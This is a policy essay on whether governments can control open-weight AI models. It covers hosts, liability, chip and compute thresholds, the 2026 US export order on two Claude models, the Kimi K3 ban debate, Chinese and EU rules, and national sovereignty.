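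A company that only rents out computers has less control, because it usually doesn't know which model a customer is running. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The rule never took effect, and it would not have covered the use of a finished model.

Download sites can do the most to limit a model's spread on the day it is released. If every large site refused to carry it, few people would have a copy to pass on. A site that deletes the model a month later removes only one of many sources. The size of the file also slows its spread a little. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which takes about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. That might deter someone who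 is just curious, but not an organized criminal group.

### Companies, public buyers and courts

Large companies are the easiest users to influence. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026) cited a source who said the American government was already using procurement rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure to steer companies away from Chinese models. Even without a ban, a company that sells software to the army might drop a Chinese model from its whole business because keeping two separate systems would cost more.

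Such pressure has little effect on people who intend harm. It could weaken the country's defences if banks and hospitals gave up useful open models while attackers kept using them.

Liability could reach further, because courts can order compensation from anyone they can identify. In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Suppose a host earns $10 million a year from an open model, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone uses it to cause $2 billion of damage. If the host had to pay for the damage, its expected cost would be $20 million a year, so it would add safeguards or drop the model. But if investigators could trace only one such attack in ten to the host, the expected cost would be $2 million, and the host would probably carry on as before.

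A victim usually gains little by suing the attacker, since a criminal who caused $2 billion of damage could not pay for it. Recovering money from the developer may also be hard. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which disclaims all liability. A victim who never accepted the licence might still sue, but would have to collect the money from a company in China. In practice, liability would fall mostly on hosts and on businesses that use the model openly.

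### Would large compute needs keep an open AGI governable?

How much a hardware threshold restrains people depends on how much hardware one copy of a model needs, and the American threshold is high enough to restrain only large projects. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill at least 18 H100 chips, and one copy would need about 24 with working memory included. The 760 chips at the American threshold could therefore run about 30 copies, each serving many people at once. They could also repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months.

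The table gives three possible cases for an AGI.

| One copy needs | Who could run it | Main control left |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Large companies and states | Chip sales and data-centre licences |
| 24 chips | Thousands of organisations, and anyone who can rent that many | Checks on customers by cloud companies |
| One or two desktop computers | Millions of people | Punishment after a crime |

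If each copy of an AGI needed 10,000 chips, governments could probably supervise every copy, because each one would depend on power companies and chip suppliers. An AGI that needed 24 chips would be much harder to supervise, though a careful cloud company could still refuse customers who hid their identity.

An AGI might not stay in the same row for long. If the hardware needed for a given level of ability halved every year, an AGI that needed 10,000 chips at release would run on 24 after about nine years and on one after about thirteen. If the requirement fell by three quarters every year, these times would be about four and seven years. Both rates are assumptions, but with any steady fall, large compute needs would only delay the loss of control.

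Open release would probably shorten the delay, because thousands of outsiders could try to compress the model, whereas only the developer can compress a closed one. Hobbyist groups already specialise in this. The AGI might also be small from the start. Data-centre controls would do little to restrict an AGI that could run on two linked desktop computers, as Meta's Muse Spark Open can.

Even after a model's release, governments would keep some control over large users. Fraud on a national scale, or simultaneous attacks on thousands of networks, would take many copies of the model and therefore a data centre that governments could find. A plot to release a dangerous virus might need only one copy, acting as an expert adviser. Chip controls would fail against that kind of crime once a copy could run on a private machine.

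### The withdrawal of two Claude models

Governments can cut off a closed model far more easily than an open one. On 12 June 2026 BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, BIS was concerned that someone might have found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The models became available again at the start of July.

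Until then, the United States had applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model. In the following weeks it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest closed models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

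Open developers benefited at once. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model any company could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Both must have started work before the order, so the timing was partly luck. But by July the American restrictions were increasing companies' interest in open models, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026).

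BIS could not have enforced the same order against copies of an open model, and American export law generally excludes published software and technology.

### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, people in Washington argued about whether to let American companies use it.

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese models for a year. Besides the liability order for hosts, Axios reported three plans from 2025:

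- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to them without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese AI laboratories.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

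Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and Kimi K3 gave the idea of a ban new momentum. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Another source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months.

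On 24 July a group of companies replied with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter published by Microsoft. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They also asked the government to fund more compute for start-ups and researchers.

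The letter began with 25 signatories, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). It did not commit any of these companies to publish a model, so Google and OpenAI could support it and go on selling mostly closed ones.

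Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X. He dismissed worries about Chinese models, saying that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. That position suits Nvidia, which sells the chips that free models run on. Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

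Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered his critics on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that bans meant to protect American companies would not address his most serious security concerns, Quartz (2026) reported. In the essay, which Anthropic published, he asks for three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips out of authoritarian hands
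- stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from someone else's
- requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei doubts that defenders will always gain as much as attackers. His example is biology, where defence could take years even in the best case.

Huang and Amodei therefore both oppose a ban. Their companies' interests diverge more over chips, because Amodei's first measure would reduce Nvidia's sales. The letter's signatories wanted narrow legal action against unlawful copying, and warned against broad limits on distillation, which many developers use. Amodei's second measure would also protect Anthropic's business, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to reject it.

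### The outcome without a ban

In early August the administration completed a framework for testing powerful models before release. It asks companies to submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability but exempts open ones, as Ramkumar reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), an article for The Wall Street Journal. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after release (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Axios, 2026). Officials were still negotiating separately about access to Chinese models and the government's use of them.

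The exemption of open models from government testing did limited harm while American open models trailed the best closed ones. It would be a serious gap for an AGI, because the government would test a closed AGI, which its developer could repair or withdraw, but not an open one, which nobody could recall. Amodei's proposal to test both open and closed models fits the risk better.

The administration did not put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List either. An official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but by June the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July, Uren wrote that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies (2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). By mid-October it had still not listed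 open-model developers over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhou describes a mix of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences. For instance, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Such defences can slow the next open model but don't affect models already released.

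A full ban would have been hard to design. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and whether a government could implement it. A ban on hosting would be fairly easy to enforce, because hosts advertise their services. A ban on business use would require audits, and a ban on possession would require searching private computers for the weights. Tom's Hardware reported that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. Brookings argues that other countries might retaliate, and that bans reduce the pressure on American companies to innovate.

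These objections are strong for models like Kimi K3, because the benefits are large and the extra danger seems modest. They would be weaker for an AGI that could help a novice start a pandemic. A government might then accept retaliation and poor enforcement, because stopping even half of the potential users could be very valuable.

### Chinese and European rules

China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreigners through a website, app or API.

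The American order to Anthropic cut foreigners off from a hosted service. China's draft would do almost the reverse, leaving hosted services alone but giving the state a say over what leaves the country. The exemption protects copies of Kimi K3 that are already abroad. A successor that used a listed technology might need a licence before Moonshot could publish it, and Beijing could refuse if the model seemed too dangerous or too valuable. It is hard to guess how often Beijing would refuse. Frequent refusals would undermine President Xi Jinping's appeal to other countries in July, reported by the Atlantic Council, to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

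The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's design and use, the Act waives the documentation requirement but not the other two.

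The waiver ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. By that estimate, Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so a national project of that size is just below the threshold. Training an AGI would probably far exceed it.

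Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not retrieve copies of open weights, so the Act has the most influence before release. The Act should work best on companies with large European sales, such as Meta, and less well on a start-up that earns nothing in Europe.

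### The argument from sovereignty

For most countries, keeping their own copies of a model matters more than controlling other people's. The June order, an American decision about foreigners, is the best evidence for this. A hospital in Lisbon that relied on Fable 5 lost access and could do nothing to get it back. If it had downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines, the order would not have affected its use of the model.

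If strong open models remain available, many countries have less to fear from losing the race at the frontier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a possible "third stack" that middle powers could build from open models and varied hardware to avoid depending on the United States or China. It would work only if they agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing power. If the United States and China both stopped the release of strong open models, these countries would have to rent closed systems, keep using ageing open models or pay to train their own.

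Free weights can also make a country dependent on whoever supplies the systems around them. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's open models with Huawei's earlier telecoms business, saying that China gives the weights away and sells the systems around them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, likewise argues that leading companies' advantage increasingly comes from the infrastructure, safety tools and business services around a model. It wants Europe to invest in safety and governance alongside open models. A country could change its supplier of these services more easily than replace a closed model, but only if it had staff who understood the system, or an AGI that could do their work.

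Chips are Brazil's larger weakness. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced American chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though it mostly does not apply to companies with American headquarters. Rio de Janeiro can publish and change its own model without asking anyone, but a Brazilian company that wants many new chips to run it may need American permission. Similarly, if an open AGI needed large data centres, Brazil would be free to use the weights but would depend on Washington for the capacity to run them at scale.

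If chips became plentiful or AGI needed few of them, countries would gain real independence, and each government would be responsible for the copies on its territory. That would protect Brazil from an arbitrary American order but expose it to misuse from any country whose government could not or would not police its copies.
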